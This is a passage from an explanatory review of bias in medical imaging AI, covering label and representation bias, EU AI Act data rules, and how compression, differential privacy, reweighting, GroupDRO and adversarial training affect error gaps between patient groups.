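On the chest X-rays, the two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When Ceccon and colleagues removed all the women, they also found a statistically significant increase in the gap, from 1 point to 6. That is five more missed diagnoses for every 100 ill women, relative to men, which would matter to a hospital. Larrazabal and colleagues emphasise statistical significance, but with 20 runs per comparison, a test can detect quite small differences in AUC.

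The studies also measured different things. Larrazabal and colleagues compared women's results under one training set with their results under another, while Ceccon and colleagues compared women with men under the same model. When Ceccon and colleagues removed women from the X-ray data, they also removed nearly half of the training images, and the model detected slightly less disease in both sexes. A gap can stay nearly constant while everyone gets worse care, so a stable gap doesn't prove that the missing patients lost nothing.

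Averaging can also conceal harm. Ceccon and colleagues averaged their X-ray results over 14 diseases. If removing women from the training data raised their miss rate by 20 points for four diseases and left the other ten unchanged, the average would rise by only about 6 points.

A more basic limitation of the skin experiment is that the researchers reduced the share of dark-skinned patients, who made up only 14% of the collection, but never increased it. The results show that including a few dark-skinned patients is hardly better than including none, but not what would happen if half the photographs were of dark skin. The "lighter" group covered the four lightest of the six skin types on the standard scale, so a model trained without the dark group still had some brown skin in its training data. The test set was also small, with roughly 65 tumours on very dark skin by the paper's proportions,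 so a change of 2 points amounts to one or two tumours.

The results for simple tabular models are the least relevant to medical imaging. Most came from logistic regression, which fits one coefficient to each variable. If education predicts income similarly in two groups, data from either group is enough to estimate the coefficient. A network that reads images has to learn far more, and some of what it learns may be specific to one group's anatomy.

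Equal numbers do not guarantee equal performance either. Lee and colleagues recall earlier heart MRI experiments in which White people made up 75% of the training set but had lower segmentation scores than the Black people who made up the rest. They suggest that the White participants' hearts may have varied more. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (Klingenberg and colleagues, 2023) found better results for women even though, as Lee and colleagues note, the training data were balanced by age and sex. Representation probably matters up to a point that depends on the task and on how different the subgroup's images are.

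### When wrong labels do the most damage

A model can reproduce a prejudice against women only if its inputs reveal which patients are women. To test this, Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict the subgroup from the inputs, and used its AUC to measure how much the inputs reveal. They call the revealing features proxies. In the four comparisons where that AUC was above 0.9, flipping all the positive labels widened the gap by 27 to 47 points. In the two where it was below 0.7, the gap grew by 4 points in one and not at all in the other. When a model can't separate the groups, wrong labels for one group tend to lower its predictions for both.

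A network could predict sex from the chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.998, so if women are underdiagnosed in the training labels, it can learn to underdiagnose them too. Ceccon and colleagues reduced the effect of flipped labels in tabular data by deleting the columns that most revealed a patient's group, but the anatomy that reveals sex can't be deleted from an X-ray in the same way.

Ceccon and colleagues claim that with 20% of positive labels flipped, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged subgroup out of training. For the skin photographs, the gap was 5 points smaller without dark-skinned patients than with mislabelled ones, but the standard deviation of that difference was 8 points. Only one of the eight comparisons, which concerned income and marital status, favoured omission by more than its standard deviation. They list the chest X-rays as an exception where including women still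 helped, but their other results suggest otherwise, since the gap was 6 points with no women and 9 with mislabelled women. The safer conclusion is that adding patients with badly biased labels may not help them. This doesn't mean developers should exclude them, and Ceccon and colleagues explicitly warn against using their results to neglect inclusion.

Both experiments used the existing X-ray labels as the correct answers, although software had extracted them from radiologists' reports. If the radiologists missed disease more often in women, neither experiment would have revealed this.

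### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues propose that developers summarise a dataset with three numbers before choosing a remedy. They call this summary a Data Bias Profile.

- Representation difference is the advantaged subgroup's share of the data minus the disadvantaged subgroup's share.
- Separation difference is meant to detect label bias. It averages two comparisons of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. One compares the AUC within each subgroup. The other compares how reliably the model ranks ill men above healthy women with how reliably it ranks ill women above healthy men. If the labels understate women's illness, ill women get lower scores and both comparisons should favour men.
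- The third number is the AUC for predicting the subgroup from the other variables.

To test the profile, the team injected each kind of bias into the data, one at a time. The number meant to detect that bias generally rose while the other two changed little, except that the separation difference barely changed when the team flipped labels in the reoffending data. None of the three numbers requires a test set with corrected labels, which is an advantage because hospitals rarely have one.

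A high separation difference can't prove that labels are wrong, because it would also be high if the disease were harder to see in women. Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to distinguish corrupted data from data that reflect a real difference between groups, and they give no threshold for a worrying score. If the score is high, a hospital could have specialists re-examine a sample of the labels, which would be much cheaper than recruiting thousands of patients.

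They also recommend giving testing priority over training when well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups are scarce. This makes sense for very small samples. If a hospital has 400 such patients, of whom 100 are ill, and the model misses 20 of the ill patients, the estimated miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could easily be from 12% to 28%. Moving half the patients into the training set would make that estimate even less precise. But those 200 patients can greatly improve a model trained on almost none like them, so the advice is weaker when performance is still rising quickly with more data.

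### Ways to get more cases

The most direct method is to recruit patients from the missing groups. Lee and colleagues list several such efforts, including a 2024 collection of skin images from four African countries and another of brain tumour scans from Nigeria. But new patients usually come from a new clinic with a different scanner. If that clinic mostly sees advanced disease, a model may learn to predict disease from traces the scanner leaves in the image. Recruiters can reduce this risk by also including healthy people and majority-group patients at the same clinic.

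Resampling takes less work, because it only repeats cases that the developer already has. In heart MRI, repeating the scans of 15 Black people almost eliminated the gap within the original collection but did not help at a London hospital. Lee and colleagues got better results there by also cropping the images, because the differences between groups lay mostly outside the heart. One network located the heart and cropped the image, and a second outlined the chambers. With cropping and repetition together, the median Dice score at the London hospital rose from 0.886 to 0.928 for White patients and from 0.879 to 0.920 for Black patients. The gap was already small and hardly changed.

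Instead of repeating existing images, a generative model can learn from them and produce new ones, such as melanomas on dark skin. This could help if the model can combine features from different patients, like dark skin from one and a melanoma from another. But it can't reliably produce a form of the disease that its training images never showed, such as melanoma on the soles of the feet. Ten thousand images generated from 30 patients are therefore much less useful than images from ten thousand patients, and the final test should use real people.

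A hospital can also adapt a finished model by training it further on local patients. In the 2022 work by Roxana Daneshjou's team, further training closed the performance gap between skin tones. According to Lee and colleagues, it also made the model at least as accurate as clinicians. The main risk is that a model adapted to one hospital may perform worse at another.

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without sharing patient records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and sends only the changes to a coordinator, which averages them and returns the result for another round. This makes it easier to include patients whose records cannot legally leave a hospital or country, but it does not correct errors in their labels. If the coordinator weights each hospital by its number of patients, as is common, a small rural clinic will have little influence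 on the model.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an independent assessment before sale. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 10*, as amended in July 2026, requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The data must suit the people and setting for which the developer intends the system, but several datasets can meet this standard in combination.

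The article gives no minimum number or share for any subgroup. In the example at the start, the smaller subgroup supplied 400 of 10,400 cases. If it made up 4% of the hospital's patients, the data would be almost perfectly representative, but its error would still be 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the larger subgroup. A developer who wanted equal errors would have to recruit more patients from the smaller subgroup than its proportional share.

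Article 10 also requires developers to use suitable labelling practices, state what they assume the data measure, and look for biases that could affect people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must then take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce those biases. If Ceccon and colleagues are right about labels, these duties may help patients more than the requirement for representative data.

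None of these requirements applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

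A new Article 4a, which already applies, replaces the old rule on using sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records, to detect and correct bias. It extends the permission from developers of high-risk systems to the organisations that use them, and to developers and users of other AI. They may process such data only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a therefore gives hospitals a clearer legal basis for checking a model's miss rate by ethnicity, but does not require them to do so.

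The rules for medical devices could still change. The 2026 regulation lets the Commission limit parts of the AI Act, including Article 10, where product law offers equal or better protection. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote in December on revising those rules.

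## What can the learning algorithm add to the bias in the data?

Even when a dataset represents its patients perfectly, a model trained on it may perform badly for a minority. Standard training minimises the average error, and most of that average comes from the majority.

### How averaging favours the majority

Suppose a model has to recommend one dose of a drug for everyone. The best dose is 5 mg for group A, which makes up 90% of patients, and 8 mg for group B, the other 10%. If training minimises the squared error, it looks for the dose *c* that makes this sum smallest:

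0.9(*c* − 5)² + 0.1(*c* − 8)²

The answer is the weighted average, 5.3 mg. The squared error is 0.09 for group A and 7.29 for group B, which is 81 times as large, even though every dose in the data was correct. Collecting data from twice as many patients in the same proportions would not change the average or the errors.

If the developer gives the two groups equal weight, the answer becomes 6.5 mg and the squared error is 2.25 for both. The average over all patients rises from 0.81 to 2.25, because nine in ten of them are now worse off. Without this reweighting, minimising the absolute error instead of the squared error gives 5 mg, which is correct for group A and 3 mg too low for everyone in group B. Birhane (2026) warns in *Algorithmic Bias*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that a model may favour the majority when its training treats all errors equally.

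A model that can tell the groups apart and fits them separately recommends 5 mg and 8 mg, and makes no error for either. If the records contain the information needed to distinguish the groups but the model is too rigid to use it, the error is misfit, and therefore algorithmic. If the records don't contain that information, even the best model would recommend 5.3 mg for both groups, and the hospital would need to start recording it to correct the error.

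### Rare diseases and rare patients

The model that Norori and colleagues described, which is 80% accurate because it calls everyone healthy, illustrates an imbalance between classes (ill and healthy). It misses every ill patient, male or female, so it is useless but treats the sexes equally. Subgroups can be imbalanced even when classes are not. For example, a dataset could contain equal numbers of ill and healthy patients but nine men for every woman. Giving ill patients more weight in training would not correct the shortage of women, though it would help if ill patients were scarce.

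The two problems combine when a condition is rare in one subgroup. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. The networks missed 63% of the blond men and only 19% of the blond women, even though their overall error rate was lower for men (2.4%) than for women (7.2%). A heart disease model could similarly be accurate for young women as a group but miss a large share of the few who are ill.

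### Hooker's case against blaming the data

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, argues that the way a model is designed and trained can also contribute to its bias. She describes the assumption of many researchers that a model simply reflects the bias in its data as a "surprisingly sticky belief". Developers already accept that their choice of architecture, loss function and training settings affects accuracy, and she sees no reason to think fairness is any different. She compares training to building a house with a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms.

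Hooker also argues that datasets are hard to repair in practice. Developers need to know in advance which characteristic is causing harm, and they need complete records of it and of anything that could stand in for it, but they seldom have either the knowledge or the records. She adds that blaming the data allows people who design models to treat bias as somebody else's problem.

She gives three examples of design choices that can harm minorities: compression, differential privacy and the length of training. The experiments she cites come from outside medicine, so they leave open whether the same harms appear in clinical tests.

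### Compression

Compression shrinks a network so it can run on a phone or other cheap device. Pruning deletes some of the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, while quantization stores them less precisely. When Hooker and colleagues pruned 95% of the weights in the hair colour networks, overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate rose, in relative terms, by 50% for men and 6% for women. They concluded that compression consistently amplifies disparities.

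This conclusion depends heavily on using relative changes. The false positive rate for men started at 0.9%, so a 50% rise is less than half a percentage point. The miss rate rose by about 5 points for men and 8 points for women, which narrowed the gap from 44 points to 41. The gaps between older and younger people widened on both measures, but by less than 2 points. Compression clearly affected some people more than others, but it did not always hurt the worse-served group most.

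The clinical evidence is strongest for rare diseases. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) used four methods to prune networks for chest X-rays and skin lesions. With every method, performance generally fell sooner and further for rare diseases than for common ones. They suspect that a network develops many overlapping ways to recognise a disease that is common in its training data, but few for a rare one. They did not compare demographic subgroups.

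Woergaard and Selvan (2026), in *FairQuant*, tested a compression method on skin images that takes account of subgroups when deciding which parts of a network to store more precisely. The method used 4 to 6 bits per weight on average and performed better for the worst-served group than uniform compression at either 4 or 8 bits, although other fairness measures were about the same. *Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning* (2025) describes an earlier method, FairPrune, which deletes weights that contribute disproportionately to accuracy for particular subgroups. The harm from compression therefore depends on how developers compress a model, and some forms of pruning may narrow the gap between groups.

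An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. In one example from *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), compressing a language model raised its preference for stereotypes by about 6 points for men and lowered it by about 4 points for women, while the overall figure hardly changed.

### Differential privacy

An attacker can sometimes tell from a trained model whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. Differential privacy makes this harder by limiting how much any one record can influence the model. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and smaller values make it stricter. At ε = 1, any training result is at most about 2.7 times as likely with a patient's record as without it, apart from a tiny added probability.

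In ordinary training, each case produces a gradient, which is used to adjust the model's weights to reduce the error on that case. Private training shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed limit, a step called clipping, and then adds random noise.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed why differentially private training is worse for rare cases. In a set of handwritten digits, they cut the number of eights from 5,851 to 500. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient, or pull on the model, from the eights was 12, against less than 3 for the common digits. Capping each gradient at 1 shrinks a gradient of 12 to a twelfth of its size but a gradient of 3 only to a third, so the eights lose most of their extra influence. A batch of 256 images also contained only two or three eights, so the noise added for privacy could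 easily outweigh them.

Without privacy protection, the model recognised 97% of eights and 99% of twos. Clipping alone reduced recognition of eights to 93%. With both clipping and noise, the model recognised 77% of eights and 98% of twos. The training images were the same throughout, so the change in procedure widened the gap from 2 points to 21.

Google's PAIR research group reports that adding differential privacy to one model reduced the influence of Black patients' data. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger clinical test that measured performance directly, with mixed results. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, they used 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets, started training from five sets of weights, and compared the AUC across three age bands and both sexes. The table shows averages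 over the five datasets, and strict privacy means ε of at most 1.

| Source of the starting weights | Age gap in AUC without privacy | Age gap with strict privacy | AUC of worst subgroup with strict privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other chest X-rays | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.782 |
| Other chest X-rays, with private training | 0.061 | 0.072 | 0.697 |
| Unlabelled web images | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.663 |
| Labelled everyday images | 0.066 | 0.062 | 0.613 |
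| Random numbers | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.498 |

Privacy widened the age gap in three cases and narrowed it in two. These changes are small, and the team trained only one model for each combination of dataset, starting weights and privacy level, so some of them may be due to chance. The model with the narrowest gap was no better than guessing for anyone. In every row, performance for the worst-served subgroup fell under strict privacy, by 0.059 to 0.177.

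The choice of starting weights made a large difference to the worst-served patients. But starting weights contain what a network learned from other images, so it is debatable whether this is an effect of the algorithm or of more data.

### Length of training

A model may learn more slowly about the smaller group even if it can fit both groups perfectly. Suppose the dosing model has a separate estimate for each group, and both start at 0 mg. In each round, training moves an estimate in proportion to its error and to the group's share of the patients. With a suitable step size, each round removes 90% of the remaining error for group A but only 10% for group B. After 10 rounds, the estimate is 5.0 mg for group A and 5.2 mg for group B. Group B's estimate takes about 50 rounds to get close to 8 mg, so if a developer stops training early, the model's dose for these patients will be much too low.

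Hooker cites research in which neural networks learned unusual cases later than typical ones. There is little clinical evidence on this point. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained chest X-ray classifiers for either 5 or 30 passes through the data. In one comparison, the overall AUC was 0.770 after both 5 and 30 passes, but the longer training made it much easier to tell which patients were in the training set. They did not report how the length of training affected the gaps between subgroups.

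### The strongest reply

Someone who thinks data is the main cause of bias could reply that Hooker's examples all begin with a shortage of data. Private training did badly on the eights because the researchers had removed over 90% of them. With equal numbers of eights and twos, clipping and noise would probably have harmed both about equally. On this view, the algorithm magnifies a fault in the data, and fixing the data would remove the problem.

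Jones and Glocker also support this view, since even an error-free model would repeat doctors' missed diagnoses. The incomplete records that Hooker describes also limit some algorithmic remedies, because a developer cannot give a group more weight without knowing who belongs to it.

The reply is convincing about wrong labels but less so about small groups. If a harm requires both a shortage of data and a particular training procedure, changing either can prevent it. Five hundred eights were enough for ordinary training to reach 97% accuracy. A hospital that cannot find more patients from a small group can still choose not to compress its model.

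A small share of the data doesn't always lead to poor performance. In another of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, reptiles were relatively rare among the training photographs, but models recognised them well with or without privacy protection. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Its AUC was 0.86 for Black patients (9% of the data), 0.91 for Asian patients (2%) and 0.97 for Hispanic patients (3%). The model did significantly better for White patients than for Black patients, but its differences between White patients and the two smaller groups could be due to chance. This is evidence that patient numbers don't explain every difference in performance. It doesn't show that the algorithm was at fault, because the records may have been less informative about Black patients.

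### Bias amplification

Bias amplification means that a difference between subgroups is larger in a model's predictions than in its training labels. The usual calculation subtracts one gap from the other:

amplification = (share of A flagged − share of B flagged) − (share of A labelled ill − share of B labelled ill)

Suppose doctors have diagnosed a disease in 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and a model's only input is the patient's group. Its best estimate of risk is 60% for everyone in A and 40% for everyone in B. With a decision threshold of 50%, it flags all of group A and none of group B. The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 100, an amplification of 80 points. The threshold caused all of this amplification, because the predicted risks still differ by 20 points.

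This measure depends on how many people the model flags, not on whether it flags the right people. The error rates that Hooker and colleagues published imply that about 2% of the men and 20% of the women in their test photographs were blond, and that the uncompressed networks labelled about the same percentages blond. Amplification was therefore close to zero, even though the networks missed 63% of the blond men and 19% of the blond women, because false positives roughly equalled the misses. Heavy pruning raised the miss rate for both sexes, yet amplification fell to about −2 points, which looks like an improvement.

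The measure also takes the labels as its standard. A model that copies doctors' failure to diagnose women has an amplification of zero.

### Recognising race, sex and age from images

In 2022 a team led by Judy Gichoya showed that neural networks can identify patients' self-reported race from medical images. Clinicians cannot do this from a chest X-ray. Training can pick up any pattern that differs between groups, however faint, so nobody has to program a network to look for race. In heart MRI, for example, most of the patterns useful for identifying race lay outside the heart.

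In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) use "separability" to mean how easily a patient's subgroup can be identified from an image. They measured it by the AUC of a network trained to predict the subgroup. For chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.95 for race (White or non-White) and 0.92 to 0.93 for age (under 60, or 60 and over). It was lower for skin images, at 0.89 for skin type in one collection and 0.72 for sex in another.

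Separability affects what a model does with biased labels. Suppose a certain image means a 60% chance of disease for anyone, but doctors overlooked a quarter of the ill patients in group B. Only 45% of group B's patients with this image then have a positive label. If the decision threshold is 50%, there are three possible results:

- If the model can tell the groups apart, it predicts 60% for group A and 45% for group B, so it misses the ill patients in B.
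- If it can't tell them apart and B makes up 20% of patients, it predicts 57% for everyone and flags both groups. The wrong labels do no harm here.
- If it can't tell them apart and B makes up 80%, it predicts 48% for everyone and misses the ill patients in both groups. An audit that only compared the groups would find nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested this idea on 11 combinations of dataset and characteristic from the fairness benchmark MEDFAIR. In each, they marked a quarter of the ill patients in one subgroup as healthy, then trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals. When separability was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy tended to fall for the mislabelled subgroup but mostly not for the other.

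This matches what Ceccon and colleagues found when they flipped labels. However, every combination above 0.9 involved chest X-rays and every one below it involved skin or retinal images, so some of the difference could come from the type of image or the size of the dataset.

### Why recognition does not prove use

A network that can recognise a patient's sex might not use it for diagnosis. If the signs of disease in an image already contain everything relevant to the label, knowing the patient's sex does not improve the prediction, so training does not favour using it.

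Jones and colleagues measured how much subgroup information their disease models had kept by retraining only each network's final layer to predict the subgroup. Models trained on the altered labels kept more of this information when the images contained more of it. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship, though 11 combinations are too few to rule one out. The layer that makes the diagnosis may not use information about sex even if the network contains it.

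A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether the diagnoses change. Askari and Golnari did this with two networks that turn chest X-rays into lists of numbers, from which a smaller model makes the diagnosis. They altered those numbers so that a linear model could no longer predict sex, race or age from them, then measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a recorded finding whom the diagnostic model classified as healthy.

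In one network, underdiagnosis was initially 17 points higher in patients under 40 than in the largest age group, and erasure reduced this gap to 5 points. In the other, the gap fell from 14 points to 10. The gap between Black and White patients changed little in one network (from 11 points to 10) and by an uncertain amount in the other. The gap between men and women was close to zero before and after erasure, even though sex could be identified almost perfectly from one of the networks. How well a network encodes a characteristic is therefore a poor guide to how much underdiagnosis differs between groups.

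The erasure was incomplete, since a more flexible model could still identify sex from one network's numbers with an AUC of 0.994. In one network, patients aged 80 and over had 3 points less underdiagnosis than the largest group before erasure and about 4 points more afterward. A change like this does not prove that the original model used age improperly, because age is medically relevant.

### Measuring the algorithm's contribution

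An auditor can find out how much the algorithm contributes to a gap by keeping the training cases, labels and test patients the same while varying the architecture, loss function and training length. If developers plan to compress the model or add privacy protections, the auditor should test it with and without those steps.

Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, because changing the seed can change the gap. The seed determines things such as the model's starting weights and the order of the training cases. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 models at each level of compression. Askari and Golnari used three seeds for their main results and describe the resulting confidence intervals as crude.

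The results below are invented and show averages over ten seeds. The gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Version | Miss rate, group A | Miss rate, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Larger network | 10% | 17.5% | 7.5 points |
| Equal weight for each group | 11% | 14% | 3 points |

With ten seeds per version, the standard error of a difference between two average gaps is about 0.9 points. The larger network's half-point improvement could easily be chance, but the 5-point improvement from equal weighting is too large to be chance. At least part of the original gap therefore depends on the training procedure. The miss rates for each group show that most of the improvement came from finding more ill patients in group B, though the model also missed slightly more in group A.

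The remaining 3 points might come from the data or the disease, but another training method might also remove some of them. Changing the seed does not account for chance differences in which patients are in the test set, so the auditor should also recalculate the gap on resampled sets of test patients. If the labels are wrong, all of these figures may be misleading.

When patients' subgroups are not recorded, an auditor can compare different models' predictions for individual cases. Hooker and colleagues looked for photographs on which most of their compressed networks disagreed with most of the uncompressed ones. With 90% of the weights pruned, they found 3,229 such photographs, and under-represented characteristics were more common among them than in the training data. Both sets of networks did badly on these photographs, but this is partly a result of the selection method, because when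 two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, one must be wrong. A clinician could check a similar list of patients for shared characteristics.

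## Can a model be trained to err more equally across groups?

Developers can change a model's training objective or adjust its output after training, and either can narrow the gap in error rates between groups. But sometimes the gap narrows because the model gets worse for one group without improving for the other, and it may widen again when another hospital uses the model.

### Reweighting and worst-group training

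Reweighting makes each case from a small subgroup count for more in the average error. In the earlier dosing example, giving both groups equal weight moved the recommended dose from 5.3 mg to 6.5 mg. A refinement sets the weights by subgroup and diagnosis together:

weight = (subgroup's share of cases × diagnosis's share of cases) / share of cases with both

Suppose 300 of the 600 men and 80 of the 400 women in the training data have a diagnosis of heart disease. Each diagnosed woman gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.38 / 0.08 = 1.9, and each diagnosed man a weight of 0.76. In the weighted data, 38% of each sex has a diagnosis, so lowering the estimates for women in general does not improve the model's fit.

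*Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of a model that predicted postpartum depression. The model had given Black women the same risk scores as healthier White women. Reweighting cut the gap in miss rates from 19 percentage points to 2 and worked better than deleting race from the data.

Reweighting is most useful when a subgroup has enough cases to learn from but too few to affect the average. It adds no new patients, so if a subgroup has only a handful of cases, heavy weights may make the model fit the peculiarities of those cases. And if women in the example really have heart disease less often, the weights will make the model overestimate their risk.

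During training, group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) computes the average error in every subgroup after each batch of cases and gives more weight to the subgroup with the highest error. In effect, it tries to minimise the highest subgroup error.

This can go wrong when the worst subgroup's error is mostly noise. In the dosing example, GroupDRO would also choose 6.5 mg. Now suppose the right dose for group B varies between patients in ways that can't be predicted from the records, which adds 4 to that group's squared error at any dose. GroupDRO will then choose about 7.2 mg, where both groups have a squared error of about 4.7. Compared with 6.5 mg, this lowers group B's error from 6.25 but raises group A's from 2.25. If group B's error is high because its labels are wrong, GroupDRO will concentrate on fitting the wrong labels.

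### Removing subgroup information

Adversarial training uses two networks. The first turns an image into a list of numbers and makes a diagnosis from it, while the second tries to identify the patient's subgroup from the same list. The first network trains to minimise:

diagnosis error − λ × the second network's error

The constant λ sets how much weight training gives to hiding the subgroup. As the two networks train against each other, the list should reveal less about the patient's subgroup. This can remove a shortcut, such as treating dark skin as a sign that a lesion is harmless because few dark-skinned patients in the training data had cancer.

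The method does not distinguish shortcuts from real medical differences. In the earlier example, where the same image indicated a 10% risk for a man and a 40% risk for a woman, a model that cannot use sex predicts 16% for both. If the decision threshold is 20%, the model will clear all the women with that image.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, proved that removing subgroup information cannot improve a model's performance if the test patients resemble the training patients. An ideal model will already have discarded the information if it doesn't help to predict the label, and if it does help, removing it makes the predictions worse. The method can therefore improve performance only if subgroup has a misleading association with the label in the training data and the model will be used where that association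 is absent.

They also ran 660 training runs on X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. With unaltered data, adversarial training left accuracy about the same or lowered it. They then altered one subgroup's training data and tested the models on unaltered data. Adversarial training helped that subgroup when they had corrupted its images and a network could easily recognise it. It helped little when they had changed how common the disease was in the subgroup or mislabelled its images. When subgroups were hard to recognise, adversarial training substantially lowered accuracy for both, perhaps because the signs of the subgroup and of the disease were harder to separate.

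### Separate thresholds and separate models

A hospital that has bought a finished model can still set a different decision threshold for each subgroup. The invented model in the first table underestimated risk in group B but ranked the group's patients well, so a lower threshold for that group would find more of the ill patients without retraining. Separate thresholds can't fix poor ranking, though. If a model can hardly distinguish ill from healthy patients in group B, a lower threshold will find more ill patients only by also flagging many healthy ones. The hospital also has to know each patient's subgroup when it uses the model.

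Another option is to retrain the finished model briefly. *SWiFT*, a method by Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), estimates how much each weight in a network contributes to bias and to diagnosis. It then trains the network on a small dataset with equal numbers from each subgroup, mainly changing the weights that matter more for bias. The dataset was at most a quarter the size of the original training set, which makes the method practical for hospitals that can't obtain the original data, although they still need reliable labels for the new cases.

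Developers can also train a separate model for each subgroup. This avoids the errors that come from fitting one model to both men and women when a disease looks different in them. But each model then learns from fewer patients. A model trained only on X-rays from 400 women, for example, can't learn what a healthy lung looks like from the X-rays of 10,000 men. A common compromise is to share most of the network and give each subgroup its own final layer.

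### The MEDFAIR benchmark

Early studies of these methods were encouraging. Huang and colleagues found eight attempts to reduce racial bias in clinical models, and all eight succeeded by the measure the researchers had chosen. But most such studies used only one or two datasets.

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) made a much broader comparison in *MEDFAIR*, training over 7,000 models on ten datasets, from chest X-rays to brain scans. They tested ten alternatives to standard training, including resampling, GroupDRO and several ways to remove subgroup information. None was significantly better than standard training in overall AUC, the AUC of the worst-served subgroup or the gap between subgroups, and the same was true when they tested models on data from a different source. SWAD, which ranked highest for overall and worst-subgroup AUC, averages the network's weights from many points in training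 and does not use subgroup information.

The other methods may still work in some cases. The benchmark tested whether any method was reliably better across all the datasets, and a method that helped greatly with one type of fault could fail that test. Zong and colleagues point out that real datasets often have several faults at once, such as too few patients and wrong labels, while most methods address only one.

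A simpler step, changing how the final version of a model is chosen, did help. Developers normally save many versions, trained with different settings or for different lengths of time, and keep the one with the best overall performance. Suppose one version has an AUC of 0.90 for men and 0.78 for women, and another has 0.88 and 0.83. If most patients are men, the first may have the higher overall AUC. Zong and colleagues instead discarded any version that another could beat for one subgroup without doing worse for the rest. They then kept the version with the highest AUC for its worst-served subgroup, which in this example would be the second.

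With standard training, this rule significantly improved the AUC of the worst-served subgroup without significantly reducing overall AUC. The rule requires enough patients from each subgroup to compare the versions reliably. One of the benchmark's datasets had only 110 scans, and with so few, a version may look best for a subgroup just by chance.

### Levelling down

Later work extended these tests to foundation models, large networks that learn from huge collections of images before developers adapt them to particular tasks. In *FairMedFM*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2024) evaluated 20 foundation models on 17 datasets and concluded that existing methods for reducing bias are "not always effective". The table shows the average AUC on three datasets after the team adapted models by training a small number of additional weights.

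| Training method | AUC, women | AUC, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8325 | 0.8130 | 0.0195 |
| Resampling | 0.8432 | 0.8246 | 0.0186 |
| GroupDRO | 0.7995 | 0.7873 | 0.0122 |
| Adversarial | 0.8008 | 0.8070 | 0.0062 |

Adversarial training produced the smallest gap between women and men, but the model was less accurate for both than one trained in the standard way. Resampling worked best for both sexes but hardly changed the gap, so a hospital that looked only at the gap would have chosen the wrong model.

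Levelling down means narrowing a gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Suppose a model misses 10% of ill men and 20% of ill women. If a programmer made it stop flagging one in nine of the ill men it currently flags, it would miss 20% of both groups, but no woman would be better off. Training that penalises the gap can unintentionally have the same effect, since making one group's predictions worse is often easier than improving the other's.

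Zong and colleagues suggest that the right goal depends on the decision. When patients compete for a few intensive care beds, it makes sense to limit the gap between groups, because a bed given to one patient is not available to another. In diagnosis, finding a man's cancer does not stop anyone from finding a woman's, so they favour making the results for the worst-served subgroup as good as possible.

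### Matching score distributions

Papers that introduce a new method still tend to report better results than the benchmarks do. *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*, for example, describes a method that reduced differences between pairs of subgroups by over 35%, while AUC typically changed by less than 1%.

One of the most striking recent results is for CMAC-MMD, a method from Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*, a paper that *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2026. It applies to models that diagnose by comparing an image with written descriptions. For each training image, it calculates a score:

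score = similarity to the correct description − similarity to the closest wrong description

A high score means the prediction is correct and confident, and a score near zero means it is borderline. The method then uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy to measure how much the distribution of scores differs between each pair of subgroups, and adds half the average difference to the usual training error. It compares whole distributions because two subgroups can have the same average score even if one has many more borderline cases. The method uses patients' subgroups only during training, so the model can be used in the clinic without them.

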